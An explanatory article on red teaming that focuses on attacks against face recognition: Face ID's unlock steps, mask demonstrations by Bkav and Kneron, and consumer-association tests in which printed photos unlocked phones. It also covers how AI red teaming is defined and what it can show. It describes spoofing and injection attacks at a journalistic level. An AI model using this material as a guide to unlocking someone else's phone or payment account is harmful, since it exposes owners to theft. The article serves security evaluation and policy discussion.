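# Red teaming of AI and security systems: what specialist testers find and how such testing could be required

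## What red teaming is, and where a recognition system can be attacked

Red teaming is the practice of testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would, within agreed or self-imposed limits, to find out how it fails. The testers may work for the company that makes the system, a security firm, a government laboratory or a consumer association, and some are researchers who bought the product in a shop. Their targets include office buildings, computer networks, phones that unlock by face recognition, cars that read speed-limit signs, weapons scanners and chatbots. Companies and governments now cite such tests as grounds for trusting an AI system, so it matters what a given test can establish and whether the law should require one before a system goes on sale.

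The *red team* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the term as a group authorised to imitate an adversary's attack on an organisation, so that the defenders learn what a successful attack would do and which defences work. This definition excludes a researcher who attacks a phone without asking its maker, though everyday usage includes them. The wider sense is more useful for recognition systems, which turn sensor data into a judgement such as "this is the owner's face" or "this is a weapon", because people acting without permission have found some of these systems' best-known faults.

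A penetration test is narrower than a red team exercise. The University at Albany (2019) defines it as security testing in which authorised evaluators mimic real attacks to get round the security features of an application, system or network. According to NIST's *red team exercise*, a red team exercise targets an organisation's missions and business processes. If a bank hired both, the penetration testers would examine the login page and list its weaknesses. The red team, told to move money out of an account, may ignore the login page and telephone the help desk.

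Benchmarks and audits differ from red teaming because nobody plays the attacker. A benchmark scores every system on the same fixed set of inputs, which makes systems easy to compare. A red team changes its attack when the first one fails, so its result depends on who attacked and for how long. An audit checks a system or an organisation against a list of requirements. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) repeats a warning from older security literature that red teaming "is not an audit", and that people who mistake it for one may share less about possible weaknesses.

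Every result also depends on a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is and what access, skill, money and time they have. *Red Team Methodology*, a guide from the red team at Sandia, a US national laboratory, describes adversaries by their knowledge, access and resources, and adds risk tolerance and motivation, which are harder to measure. It also warns that a team with the skill to imitate a dangerous adversary may not use all of that skill in a given assessment, and that without a written adversary model nobody would notice. A failed attack can therefore mean either that the system is strong or that the testers did not try hard enough.

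### From war games to computer networks

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces red teaming to the tactical war games of the Prussian army in the early nineteenth century. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, ran military simulations for the US government. By the 1960s the US military was using the term "red team" for the side that modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour, with blue for the United States. After intelligence failures in Iraq, the US Army set up a school at Fort Leavenworth that trained officers in a form of red teaming based on argument rather than break-ins, in which they challenged assumptions and brought contrary views into planning.

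Computer security adopted the more literal kind of red teaming. According to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), security experts or an organisation's own members usually plan and carry out attacks on the organisation's systems and practices, under limits that prevent lasting damage, and sometimes a blue team responds. The report proposed extending the practice to AI. It left open how far the skills needed to undermine an AI system overlap with those needed to build one, which still matters for choosing testers.

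### What the word covers in AI

The meaning of red teaming widened when the term was applied to AI. A US executive order of 2023 defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", and its examples included "harmful or discriminatory outputs". The US government has since rescinded the order, as *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes, but the broad usage has stayed. It covers acts that a security tester of the 1990s would not have recognised as attacks, such as coaxing a racist insult out of a chatbot. The failure in that case is the output itself, not a stolen password or a network break-in.

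Feffer and colleagues looked at six published exercises on language models and found they had little in common. Some tested for a specific danger, such as risks to national security, and others for "harmful" behaviour in general. The attackers were handpicked experts, crowdworkers, visitors to a live event or other language models. Testers with limited time tended to return to whichever kind of harm was easiest to produce, so they may not have tried harder attacks. Feffer and colleagues conclude that offering red teaming as an answer to every worry about AI verges on "security theater". The six cases are known mostly through what companies chose to publish, so they cannot show what those companies do in private. The criticism that red teaming is vaguely defined still holds, because it concerns the public definitions.

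In *AI Red Teaming*, Spring and Bawa, writing as officials of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), define AI red teaming as third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems. They treat it as part of AI testing and evaluation, which they treat as part of software testing, a discipline with more than four decades of practice. They argue that the features people think peculiar to AI are old. In 1986 a software fault in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths, and the fault was of a kind that appears unpredictably and is hard to reproduce. Ordinary software can also react wildly to tiny changes of input. With a 2021 flaw in the web server NGINX, changing one or a few bytes could give an attacker control of the whole machine. Spring and Bawa accept that the tools for AI differ, and want the effort to go into those tools rather than into a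 parallel testing regime.

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), a research paper, similarly treats AI red teaming as a specialised branch of cybersecurity red teaming and urges AI testers to examine the non-AI parts of a system too. That advice fits recognition systems well, because the neural network is only one of their several parts.

CISA's definition is narrower than common usage because it specifies "third-party" testing. Microsoft and Google have their own AI red teams, whose work would not count under that definition. The executive order referred to testing "in collaboration with developers" and did not require an outside tester. It seems better to use "red teaming" in the broad sense and state who carried out each test and who paid for it.

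### One attempt to unlock a phone

Apple's Face ID is a convenient example of a recognition system, since the company describes its parts in public. In order, with most details from Apple's *Biometric security*:

1. Enrolment. The owner shows the phone their face in a variety of poses. The phone turns the images into a mathematical representation, usually called a template, and stores it in encrypted form.
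2. Sensor. When the phone wakes, its camera looks for a face and checks that the eyes are open and directed at the device. It then projects thousands of infrared dots, reads them back as a depth map, and takes a flat infrared image as well. It signs these data digitally and sends them to the Secure Enclave, a protected part of the hardware.
3. Liveness detection. A separate neural network, which Apple's *Facial matching security* describes as trained to spot spoofing, looks for signs of a photograph or mask.
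4. Comparison. Another network turns the new capture into a mathematical representation and compares it with the template. The product of such a comparison is a score for how alike the two are.
5. Threshold and decision. If the score reaches a preset value and the other checks pass, the phone unlocks.
6. Fallback. After five failed attempts the phone demands the passcode.

If a face narrowly fails to match and the user types the passcode straight afterwards, the phone takes another capture and may add it to the stored face data. This lets Face ID adapt to changes such as a new beard, but it also means that anyone who knows the passcode can confirm to the phone that the face is the owner's.

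Standards bodies call step 3 presentation attack detection. NIST's *Glossary* defines liveness detection as only the part of this that looks for signs of a living person present at the moment of capture, but most people use the term for the whole defence against fakes.

A presentation attack enters at step 2. The attacker holds a printed photograph, a mask or an artificial fingerprint in front of the sensor, which works normally but captures a false object. An injection attack enters after the sensor. The attacker feeds in a recorded or synthetic video as if the camera had just captured it, so no physical fake is needed. iTeh Standards' *Biometric data injection attack detection*, the public sample of a European specification of November 2024, places this attack before the system extracts the features it will compare. It also refers to an international standard that lists nine points of attack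 on a biometric system. According to ISO/IEC (2023)'s summary of its scope, that standard deals only with attacks at the capture device. A product can therefore pass a test for masks and photographs without being tested for injection attacks.

The two attacks suit different criminals. A thief with a stolen phone has the sensor and will probably try a photograph. Someone opening bank accounts remotely under other people's names controls the device that supplies the video, and can replace the camera with software. According to a speaker from the testing firm Ingenium, quoted in the trade publication Biometric Update, injection is somewhat harder to start with but can be scaled up in a way that physical fakes cannot. The two attacks also need different defences. Apple's digital signature on the camera data helps against injection but not against a good mask in front of a genuine camera. Android's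 *Measure biometric unlock security* requires a secure system to prevent even an attacker who has taken over the operating system from reading the raw biometric data or inserting false data to influence the decision.

### False acceptance, false rejection and deliberate fakes

The threshold in step 5 can go wrong in two directions. A false acceptance lets in someone who is not the owner. A false rejection turns the owner away. (NIST's terms for the comparison errors behind them are false match and false non-match.) If $S$ is the score and $t$ the threshold, the two rates are

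$$FAR(t) = P(S \ge t \mid \text{stranger}), \qquad FRR(t) = P(S < t \mid \text{owner}).$$

Raising the threshold $t$ can only lower the rate of false matches and raise the rate of false non-matches. Suppose strangers make a million attempts to unlock an invented phone and owners make a thousand. At a threshold of 60, the phone admits 100 of the strangers' attempts and refuses 5 of the owners'. At 70, it admits 1 and refuses 40. Changing the threshold reduces one error but increases the other, and only a better sensor or matching method can reduce both. Designers usually favour a low rate of false matches, according to NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), because an owner the system refuses can try again or use another method.

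Apple advertises a figure for the first rate. Its *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords* puts the chance that a random person could unlock someone's phone with Face ID at less than one in a million, and warns that the chance is higher for twins, for siblings who look like the user and for children under 13. Engineers call this random person a zero-effort impostor, meaning someone who picks up the phone and presents their own face without trying to look like anyone else. The figure therefore does not cover someone holding a mask of the owner.

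A fake copies the features that the system compares, so a good one gets a score close to the owner's. Android's testing rules treat a test as valid only if the fake it uses can pass the comparison with anti-spoofing switched off. Raising the threshold may stop a crude copy, but a threshold strict enough to stop a good one would start to lock out the owner. Stopping good fakes therefore depends on liveness detection, which the one-in-a-million figure does not measure.

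Google's Android team added a separate measure, the spoof acceptance rate, which is the share of attempts with a fake that succeed. Mohan (2018), in *Better Biometrics in Android P*, explained that neither of the older rates accounts for an active attacker. Android's current rules set the same limit for random strangers in all three security classes, 1 in 50,000. The overall spoof acceptance rate may be up to 7% in the strongest class and up to 30% in the weakest. At the 7% limit, a fake succeeds 3,500 times as often as a random face at the 1 in 50,000 limit.

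Repeated attempts widen the gap. Five tries by random strangers, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success, give a combined chance of roughly 1 in 200,000. Five tries with a fake that works 7% of the time give about 30%, if the tries are independent. They probably are not, since a mask that fails once may fail every time on that phone, and Android's rate is an average over at least ten enrolled people. That rate also applies only when the attacker has made a decent copy and found the best angle, so estimating what an ordinary thief would achieve requires the threat model.

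### Who tests, and on whose behalf

An uninvited test is one the vendor neither requested nor agreed to. The tester buys the product, sees roughly what a criminal would see, and can publish without the vendor's approval. Many testers choose coordinated disclosure, reporting the fault privately and publishing after the vendor has had time to repair it. Uninvited testers run some legal risk, which some vendors reduce with a safe harbour, a promise not to sue good-faith testers or ban their accounts.

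Testers usually get better access when the vendor commissions the test. Feffer and colleagues found that expert teams sometimes received versions of language models without the safety guardrails, whereas crowdworkers had only the ordinary interface and a time limit. But testers give up control over what is published, and only three of the six exercises in the study led to public examples of the harmful behaviour they had found.

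A public body can also order this testing, either for a system it is buying or to protect systems that others own. CISA does penetration testing and other technical tests for federal and non-federal partners, and Spring and Bawa report that it has begun to receive requests to test language models. The agency also looks for vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure on its own initiative.

Consumer associations test products on behalf of buyers. They typically buy competing products, try the same inexpensive attack on each and publish the results by brand. These tests show whether a photograph opens a particular phone but reveal little about why, because the association cannot inspect the software.

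When the law requires a test, the vendor does not decide whether it happens. The vendor may still pay for the test and choose the laboratory, in which case the laboratory remains partly dependent on the vendor, as in commissioned work. Private rules can be nearly as binding as law. Biometric Update reports that phones need independent third-party testing of their spoof acceptance rate as part of Android's biometric compliance report. Google set this requirement, and manufacturers must meet it for their phones to count as Android-compatible.

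## Masks against Face ID and payment terminals, 2017 to 2019

Face ID's one-in-a-million figure does not cover masks, which Apple addressed separately. At the launch of the iPhone X on 12 September 2017, its senior vice president Phil Schiller said Apple's engineers had worked with professional mask makers and Hollywood make-up artists to protect the system. He showed a picture of lifelike artificial faces and said the engineers had used them to train its neural network. Wired's *We Tried Really Hard To Beat Face ID—and Failed (So Far)* (2017) pointed out that he never said all of those masks had failed to fool Face ID. He also gave no result that an outsider could check.

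### Bkav's two masks

The iPhone X went on sale on 3 November. The Vietnamese security firm Bkav (2017) received one on 5 November and five days later published a video in which a mask unlocked it. Apple had not asked for the test, and Bkav had no more access than any other buyer.

The mask, which did not look much like a person, had a 3D-printed plastic frame, paper tape in place of skin, and flat printed images for the eyes and mouth. An artist made the nose from silicone, and Bkav's staff reworked it by hand when it did not fit their needs. Cult of Mac's *Hackers claim they fooled Face ID with cheap mask* reports that the method required a five-minute 3D scan of the owner's face and that four earlier masks had failed. Bkav put the cost at about $150, but according to 9to5Mac, that covered only materials and not the many hours artists had worked.

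Ngo Tuan Anh, Bkav's vice president for cyber security, argued that the crude mask worked because Apple had trained its network on real faces and on complete artificial ones. The network could therefore recognise wholly real or wholly fake faces, but could not classify a mixture. This is plausible, since neural networks often do badly on inputs unlike their training data. But Bkav could not see inside Apple's network, and its releases describe no experiment that would distinguish this explanation from others.

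Many people who saw the video were unconvinced. AppleInsider's *Apple's Face ID with attention detection fooled by $200 mask* noted that Bkav had not filmed the enrolment, so it might have enrolled the mask instead of a face. MacDailyNews (2017) quoted the technology news site TechCrunch making the same point. If the team had kept typing the passcode after near misses, the phone might also have gradually learned the mask through the feature that lets Face ID adapt to a new beard.

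Anh gave Reuters several live demonstrations, and the phone appeared to open for the mask each time, but he declined to start again from a fresh enrolment in front of the reporter. In the Reuters story, which Fortune ran as *A Researcher Says He Fooled Face ID on Apple's iPhone X* (2017), he said that the phone and the mask had to be at very specific angles and that the mask needed refining, which could take up to nine hours. Bkav later said it took nine to ten hours. That seems to be the time needed to fit a mask to a phone, because Anh said the research as a whole had taken about a week and included many failures.

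Bkav answered both suspicions. It said that its staff had enrolled a human face in the normal way and then followed a rule of "absolutely no passcode", which would have prevented Face ID from learning the mask after a near miss. It also said that the phone stopped unlocking when anyone moved it, and argued that a phone that had learned the mask would unlock from any position. This argument is weak, since a phone might learn a mask at only one angle. The passcode rule would settle the matter if the staff followed it, but nobody outside the company watched them to confirm that they did.

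Paul Norris of the security firm Tripwire wanted to know how many attempts Bkav had needed. Face ID requires the passcode after five failed matches or once the phone has stayed locked for two days. *Security company says a mask fooled Face ID on iPhone X* (Johnson, 2017) reports Norris's point that a thief would therefore need a detailed map of the victim's face, an exact mask made from it, and a success within five tries and 48 hours. Bkav replied that the limit on attempts matters only in a real theft and that its video was meant to prove a principle. It cited its earlier attack on the iris scanner of Samsung's Galaxy S8, which took two months to prepare and then succeeded on the first try.

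Bkav's reply has some merit. A thief could practise on an accomplice's face and phone for months, and could make the victim's mask before stealing anything, so the two-day limit is less of an obstacle than Norris suggested. But by Anh's own account, the first mask needed hours of adjustment in front of the phone, and a thief with only five tries could not adjust a mask that way.

On 27 November Bkav released a second video that dealt with much of this. The new mask cost about $200 and was made of stone powder, with infrared images of the eyes glued on. Bkav said the powder fooled Face ID "at higher scores" than paper tape, but Face ID shows users no score and Bkav did not explain how it had measured one. By Bkav's account, its staff switched on the strictest security options, enrolled the owner's face and immediately put the phone in front of the mask, which unlocked it. MacRumors' *iPhone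 X Face ID Again Unlocked With Mask* (2017) confirms that the setting requiring the user's attention was on. Wired and Forbes both found the new video more convincing than the first, according to their reports archived in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 26*.

Bkav called this mask an "artificial twin" and widened its warning. Earlier in the month it had said that national leaders, heads of large corporations and billionaires should be careful, but now it told everyone that Face ID was not secure enough for business transactions. The second video does not support so broad a warning, because a thief would still need the phone and an accurate model of its owner's face. The fresh enrolment only countered the suspicion that the phone had learned the mask and removed the hours of fitting. Bkav said that cameras hidden in a room could photograph a visitor from enough angles in a few seconds,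 but its releases describe no trial of this. According to iDrop News' *Bkav Warns Face ID Isn’t Secure Enough for ‘Very Important People’*, a spokesperson told Forbes that Bkav had used a 3D scanning booth for the first mask.

Apple declined to comment and referred reporters to its web page on Face ID.

### Wired's failure, and the search for a repeat

A week before Bkav's first video, Wired had published a much more expensive attempt. It enlisted Marc Rogers, a researcher at the web security firm Cloudflare who had been one of the first people to break Apple's fingerprint reader in 2013, and Margaret Caragan, a make-up artist for film and television. Caragan cast the face of David Pierce, a Wired writer, and made masks of it in silicone, gelatin, vinyl, plaster and plastic. Rogers reasoned that colour would matter little, because Face ID has to work in a dark room and after its owner has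 tanned, so the team concentrated on proportions and texture. According to NPR (2017), a make-up artist spent 17 hours embedding thousands of eyebrow hairs with a needle. Wired spent thousands of dollars, and none of the masks unlocked the phone.

Wired could not tell how close it had come to fooling Face ID, because the system only unlocks the phone or refuses. The Wall Street Journal also failed, using a single silicone mask that Wired considered carelessly made. The Journal did fool Face ID with eight-year-old identical triplets, though Apple had warned about siblings and young children.

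Wired's failure does not show that Bkav cheated, because the two teams tested different objects. Wired made its masks as lifelike as it could, which put them close to the kind that Apple said it had trained against. Bkav's mask combined a few accurate features with flat prints, and no person would mistake it for a face. A neural network could reject Wired's masks and accept Bkav's, and that is the expected result if Anh's theory is right.

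The outside experts whom reporters consulted mostly discussed how much effort the attack would take. Terry Ray, chief technology officer of the security company Imperva, thought Face ID "probably just fine" for most people. Rogers took Bkav's claim more seriously. He was most surprised that fixed, printed eyes might deceive a system that is supposed to check whether the user is looking at it. He said that if Bkav's result held up, it would make Face ID less secure than Apple's fingerprint reader. *A Week After Release, Hackers Have Already Broken Apple's iPhone X Facial* (Low, 2017) reproduces this assessment from Wired's report.

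It is still unclear whether Bkav's result was valid, because nobody outside the company appears to have publicly reproduced either mask attack. Reuters watched the first mask work but did not control the phone, and NPR could not verify the claim. In *Apple Face ID*, Afonin (2025) reviewed eight years of attacks for ElcomSoft, a company that sells forensic software, and found no recent, reproducible report of anyone defeating the system in the wild. He also writes that later attempts by journalists and mask makers consistently failed to repeat Bkav's result. But the only such attempt in his timeline, by Wired, came before Bkav's video, so it could not have been a repeat. The record therefore contains very few serious mask tests of Face ID and should not be read as a long run of failures. Afonin credits Apple with gradually hardening the sensors and the liveness software, but he names no change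 made in response to Bkav.

Afonin recounts that in 2019 researchers at the Chinese company Tencent worked out how Face ID checks for attention and got past the check by putting a pair of glasses and some tape on a sleeping owner. This makes it easier to believe that Bkav's printed eyes worked, but because the experiment used the owner's real face, it is not evidence that a mask can replace the rest of the face.

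### Kneron's tests in shops, stations and an airport

In December 2019 Kneron, an AI company based in San Diego, announced that it had fooled face recognition in public places on the same principle. Roberts (2019) reported in Fortune (*Airport and Payment Facial Recognition Systems Fooled by Masks and Photos*) that its team had used high-quality 3D masks in shops in Asia to buy goods through the payment terminals of Alipay and WeChat, the two big Chinese payment services. At Schiphol, the largest airport in the Netherlands, the team tricked the sensor of a self-boarding terminal with a photo on a phone screen. The team said it had also got into Chinese railway stations this way.

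Published accounts of the Schiphol test differ. *Paper Masks Are Fooling Facial Recognition Software* (Holmes, 2020), in Business Insider, describes a printed mask used at a passport control gate, while Fortune describes a photo on a phone screen used at a boarding gate. Anyone can show a photo on a phone at no cost, but it should fail wherever the system checks for depth. A mask takes money and preparation. Passport control also decides who may cross a border, which a boarding gate does not. Kneron may have run both tests, but Fortune's account is safer to repeat because it came first and describes the method more precisely.

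Kneron showed The Verge, a technology news site, a video of some of the tests and asked it not to publish the video. Peters (2019), who watched it, thought it "looked pretty convincing". In the video, a tester wearing a 3D mask pays at Alipay and WeChat terminals and then feeds his identity card into a station turnstile, which accepts the mask as his face. *Facial recognition tech fooled by AI company using masks, photos* (Biong, 2019) notes that one person carried out all the tests in the video and that Kneron did not make clear whether every attempt had worked.

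The mask was a copy of the tester's own face. This is a sensible way to test liveness detection without using anyone else's account, because a terminal should reject a mask whoever wears it, but it doesn't closely reproduce a theft. The tester could pose for his own mask, and if it left his eyes uncovered, the camera saw the account holder's real eyes. A thief would have to wear a mask of the victim's face and, according to Peters, would also need digits from the victim's phone number at a payment terminal, or the victim's identity card at a turnstile. Kneron had obtained its masks from specialist makers in Japan and told Fortune that such fraud was unlikely to spread widely, though rich or famous people might be targets.

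Holmes reports that security guards had given permission for the tests at checkpoints. The results therefore apply only to the machines, since a guard who had not agreed to the test might have stopped a man in a mask.

Kneron's fakes did not fool Face ID on an iPhone X or Huawei's face recognition. Both systems use structured light, which projects dots onto a face to map its depth. Kneron said the weaker systems used ordinary colour cameras instead. Structured light explains why a photo on a screen fails against an iPhone, but it does not fully explain why a 3D mask fails, because a mask also has depth. Something else in Face ID must have rejected the masks, perhaps the network that Apple had trained on professional ones. Kneron's masks were lifelike, so its failure resembles Wired's and leaves Bkav's cruder design untested.

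Three months before Kneron's announcement, Alipay had said that its terminals used 3D face recognition and checked whether a photo, a video or software had produced the face (Zhu, 2019, *Alipay responds to risks of facial recognition payment*, China Daily). The two companies disagreed about the sensors, but Alipay did not list masks among the fakes it checked for, so its assurance about those checks and Kneron's result could both be true.

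Alipay and WeChat responded on 18 December. According to EqualOcean's *3D Printed Masks are Fooling Facial Recognition on Alipay and WeChat Pay*, Alipay said it had asked Kneron for details and that Kneron had removed its video without supplying any. WeChat said it already had several defences against videos, photos and masks. Both promised to compensate users in full for unauthorised face payments. Compensation protects customers but does not fix the terminals, which is hard to do without knowing which model failed and against what. Coordinated disclosure would have supplied those details.

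### What one success proves

A single genuine success is enough to refute a claim that masks cannot fool a system, and it gives the vendor a reason to investigate. But a phone owner or a bank needs to know how often the attack works, and neither Bkav nor Kneron published the figures needed to calculate that.

Suppose that a mask opens a phone with probability $p$ on each try, and that the tries are independent. If a tester succeeds $k$ times in $n$ tries, the natural estimate is

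$$\hat p = \frac{k}{n}.$$

A video shows the number of successes, $k$, but may omit the total number of tries, $n$. If the filmed success was the only try, the usual 95% confidence interval (the range of success rates reasonably compatible with the result) runs from 2.5% to 100%. If there were also 99 unfilmed failures, it runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%. One filmed unlock would therefore not show that a phone exceeded Android's 7% limit for its strongest class. Failed attacks also leave uncertainty. By the same method, 60 tries without a success are compatible with any rate up to about 6%.

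Bkav's demonstrations to Reuters suggest that the first mask often worked once everything was set up. But that rate applies to one finished mask, in front of one phone, at an angle the testers had spent hours finding. Counting the five masks that Cult of Mac mentions, one design in five worked. For a thief who has never met the victim, the relevant rate is the share of new faces for which Bkav's recipe produces a working mask at the first attempt, and Bkav's releases contain no data for estimating it. The consumer associations that later tried printed photographs on many phones could at least count how many models failed.

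The costs are just as hard to compare. Bkav's $150 figure excludes the scan, the four failed masks, and the wages of its staff and artists, while Wired spent thousands of dollars on an attack that failed. The price of the materials probably matters least to a criminal. Getting an accurate scan of a particular stranger's face would be harder, and neither Bkav nor Kneron tried to do that.

### Testers who compete with the vendor

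Bkav also made a smartphone, the Bphone, and its published questions and answers address whether it was trying to discredit a competitor. It replied that it had been a security company before it made phones. In 2008 it had shown that face recognition on Toshiba, Lenovo and Asus laptops was easy to fool, and had found a critical flaw in Google's Chrome browser within days of its release. This is good evidence that Bkav knew how to attack such systems, and did so, before it began developing the Bphone. The conflict of interest remains, however, and may have influenced how Bkav presented the result. Its warning to all users went further than the evidence, and its first release called Face ID "not an effective security measure" based on one mask.

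Kneron had a more direct interest, because it sold a remedy. In 2018 it was already marketing face unlock with protection against photo and video spoofs, according to Biometric Update's *Kneron facial recognition software unlocks entry-level smartphones in 0.2 seconds*. Biometric Update also reported that a Taiwanese bank had since adopted Kneron's system for door security. Kneron's chief executive, Albert Liu, told Fortune that the technology to fix these faults was available and that other firms were "taking shortcuts". Kneron said that its own software passed the mask test. In the month after the study it announced $73 million of new investment, by Holmes's account, though Biometric Update put the January round at $40 million. One of the investors was Alibaba, whose affiliate runs Alipay.

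A conflict of interest does not make the results false. A competitor has the skill to find a fault and a reason to spend money looking for one, and Apple was not going to pay for a public demonstration against its own phone. The conflict matters most when a tester chooses which attempts to show, and the remedy is to let others check the results. Bkav partly did this by naming its materials, demonstrating the first mask to Reuters and filming a fresh enrolment for the second. Kneron withheld its video and, if Alipay's account is right, told the vendor nothing.

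In February 2026, the press release *Kneron Sets New Benchmark in Secure On-Device Face Recognition* (Get News, 2026) reported that Fime, an accredited biometric laboratory, had spent a month testing Kneron's own face recognition module with fakes ranging from printed photos to complex 3D masks, and that none had succeeded. Kneron also had an obvious interest in announcing this result, but this time it named the laboratory and the international standards behind the test, so a customer can ask for the report.

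## Printed photographs against phone face unlock, 2022 to 2026

Consumer associations test every phone they review with a printed photo, a far cheaper fake than Bkav's or Kneron's masks. Which?, a British association, has a laboratory hold a printed photo of the phone's owner up to the camera. Speight reports in *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data* that this has unlocked 133 of the 208 phones tested since October 2022, or 64%. The photos unlocked 53% of phones in 2023, 72% in 2024 and 63% in 2025.

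The attack takes almost no skill. According to *Smartphones have face recognition that can be easily spoofed with 2D photo*, Which?'s 2023 press release announcing the first results, the photos were not particularly high in resolution and were printed on ordinary paper with a standard office printer. They unlocked 19 of 48 phones. Most of the 19 were cheap or mid-range, starting with a Motorola at £89.99, but another Motorola had launched at £949.99.

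Which? runs these tests without an invitation from phone makers. Darlow explains in *How we test mobile phones* that Which? buys every phone from a retailer, so no maker can supply a specially prepared one, and that the laboratory tests all of them under identical conditions. Which? spends over £65,000 a year on buying and testing at least 65 phones. The photo test is one of more than 300 checks, most of which cover features such as the camera and the battery.

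### The Dutch figures

The Dutch association Consumentenbond found something similar. Van der Staak (2026), in *Steeds meer telefoons met falende gezichtsherkenning* ("More and more phones with failing face recognition"), counted 133 phones that the association had tested since June 2023 and that shops still sold in July 2026. A photo fooled 92 of them, or 69%. By coincidence, 133 is also the number of phones that failed the Which? tests.

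TechCentral.ie's *More and more phones with failing facial recognition* (2026) compares the 69% with 43% three years earlier. The earlier figure, 26 of 60 phones, comes from *Gezichtsherkenning telefoons makkelijk te omzeilen* (van der Staak, 2023). Consumentenbond also ran the test in 2019, when a photo unlocked 42 of 110 phones (*Smartphone Facial Recognition Test*, 2019; WeLiveSecurity, 2019).

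| Association | Phones counted | Tested | Fooled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumentenbond | Published January 2019 | 110 | 42 | 38% |
| Which? | August 2022 to spring 2023 | 48 | 19 | 40% |
| Consumentenbond | August 2022 to June 2023 | 60 | 26 | 43% |
| Which? | October 2022 to early 2026 | 208 | 133 | 64% |
| Consumentenbond | June 2023 to July 2026, still on sale | 133 | 92 | 69% |

The size of the increase is uncertain. On 16 June 2026, three weeks before the 69% figure came out, Consumentenbond's *Gezichtsherkenning vaak niet veilig* (2026) reported that 53% of the tested phones then on sale failed, up from 40% three years before. Both announcements report an increase, so its direction is better supported than its size, but neither explains why the figures differ.

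The choice of phones also affects the failure rate. Motorola, Oppo and Redmi account for 53 of the 92 Dutch failures, so if Consumentenbond now tests more of their models than it used to, its failure rate would rise even if no maker's face unlock had become weaker. Model selection could also affect the yearly British figures. Speight describes 2025 as a 13% improvement, which is a relative change. The rate fell by nine percentage points, or roughly six phones at about 65 tested a year, and a different selection of models could easily produce such a change.

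The British and Dutch results may partly come from the same test, because a global consortium of consumer organisations runs joint tests of mobile phones. *How we test smartphones*, from the Australian association Choice, describes European laboratories using a method that consumer organisations from around the world decide together, and its scoring weights are close to those of Which?. *Smartphone Facial Recognition Test* quotes a reporter who in 2019 credited the study to Consumentenbond "and its international partners". Which? and Consumentenbond also name some of the same failures, such as the OnePlus 15 and the Fairphone 6. This doesn't prove that the two share a laboratory or individual handsets, and neither has announced that they do. But their totals should not be added together, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent tests would be.

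### What a uniform test adds

Bkav and Kneron published their successes without saying how many attempts they had made. The associations publish both the phones that passed and those that failed, so a reader can work out how common the fault is among the models tested, and a maker cannot easily dismiss the result as a trick that worked once on one handset.

Apple's iPhones passed, and so did some "Pro" models from Honor, which also map the face in depth. Google's Pixel 8, 9 and 10 passed with an ordinary flat camera image, and Speight attributes their success to machine learning. Makers can therefore block this attack without a depth sensor, so the lack of one does not fully explain why cheap phones failed.

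Repeating the test also catches faults that come back. Samsung's expensive S series passed the Dutch test in 2019, and in 2023 a photo fooled only one of the 12 Samsung phones Consumentenbond had recently tested. By 2026 the association was reporting failures among the S24 and S25 models, including the €1,250 S25 Ultra. Which? also fooled the S25 range, but not the later S26 series.

It is unclear what Samsung changed between the S25 and the S26. Speight calls the new result a significant step forward but gives no technical explanation, and he prints replies from other makers but not from Samsung. New hardware, better liveness detection or a stricter matching threshold could each explain the improvement. A stricter threshold would be the least reassuring, since a better photo might still unlock the phone.

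However, the associations report only whether each phone was fooled. They don't publish how many attempts the laboratory made, how many different faces it enrolled or what the lighting was, which is a serious gap. Which? said in 2023 that the photos worked "easily and repeatedly", which rules out a single lucky unlock but is not a spoof acceptance rate. Nokia replied that year that its own tests with printed pictures had found no problem on the phones that Which? fooled. Without the missing details, it is hard to tell whether one party made a mistake or the two used different photos and faces.

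### Why the fault survived publicity

Most makers did not dispute that a photo could open their phones, but said face unlock was only a convenience. In 2026 Honor told Which? that 2D face recognition has technical limits and that customers who want stronger security should consider its Pro models. Motorola recommended using a PIN, password or pattern instead of face unlock. OnePlus pointed to a notice that every user must read before switching the feature on, which says that an object or a similar-looking person could, in rare cases, fool the camera. Nothing and Oppo gave no comment for publication.

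OnePlus's phrase "rare cases" is hard to reconcile with a test in which a printed photo unlocked the phone. Which? counts a warning as adequate only if it appears prominently during setup and explicitly mentions a 2D photo or a lookalike. By that standard, Motorola and OnePlus had together released 27 models since October 2022 that a photo could unlock and that lacked an adequate warning. Xiaomi, by contrast, had flagged the risk on 26 vulnerable phones between 2023 and 2025.

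Xiaomi's record suggests one reason the fault persisted. A phone that a photo can fool can earn the Which? Best Buy label only if it carries an adequate warning. A maker can therefore keep the label by adding a sentence to the setup screen, which costs far less than repairing the face recognition. Security as a whole makes up 2% of the Which? score, against 20% for the camera, because Which? sets the weights partly by what its members say they want. Those weights are defensible in a buying guide, but they give manufacturers little commercial reason to pay for liveness detection.

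Consumentenbond's director, Sandra Molenaar, takes a harder line, arguing that a phone should have good face recognition or none at all. The counterargument is that face unlock might be used by some people who would not enter a PIN every time they check their phone, and that weak protection is better than none. Android partly addresses this by requiring anyone who enables face unlock to also set a PIN, pattern or password. Banning weak face unlock would still make phones somewhat less convenient, and the associations have not measured how often thieves use photos to unlock them. OECD's *Android Facial Recognition Flaw Allows Unauthorized Access via Photos* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards, is based on the laboratory result, so it does not show how often this happens either.

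The consumer group Which? noted in 2023 that no law held phone manufacturers to account for the quality of their biometrics and that the existing standards were voluntary, though newer European product law may change this. Manufacturers did have to meet Google's conditions to call a phone Android-compatible.

### Android's three classes

Android has three security classes for fingerprint and face systems, which differ in how many fakes a system may let through and what it may authorise. The current rules set overall limits on fakes, as well as separate limits for simple fakes, such as photos, and for those that take more time and skill, such as good masks.

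| Class | Limit overall | Simple fakes | Harder fakes | What it may authorise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (strong) | 7% | 7% | 20% | Unlocking, signing in to apps, and releasing cryptographic keys that protect payments |
| 2 (weak) | 20% | 20% | 30% | Unlocking and confirming identity in apps that accept it, but not releasing keys |
| 1 (convenience) | 30% | 30% | 40% | Unlocking the phone only |

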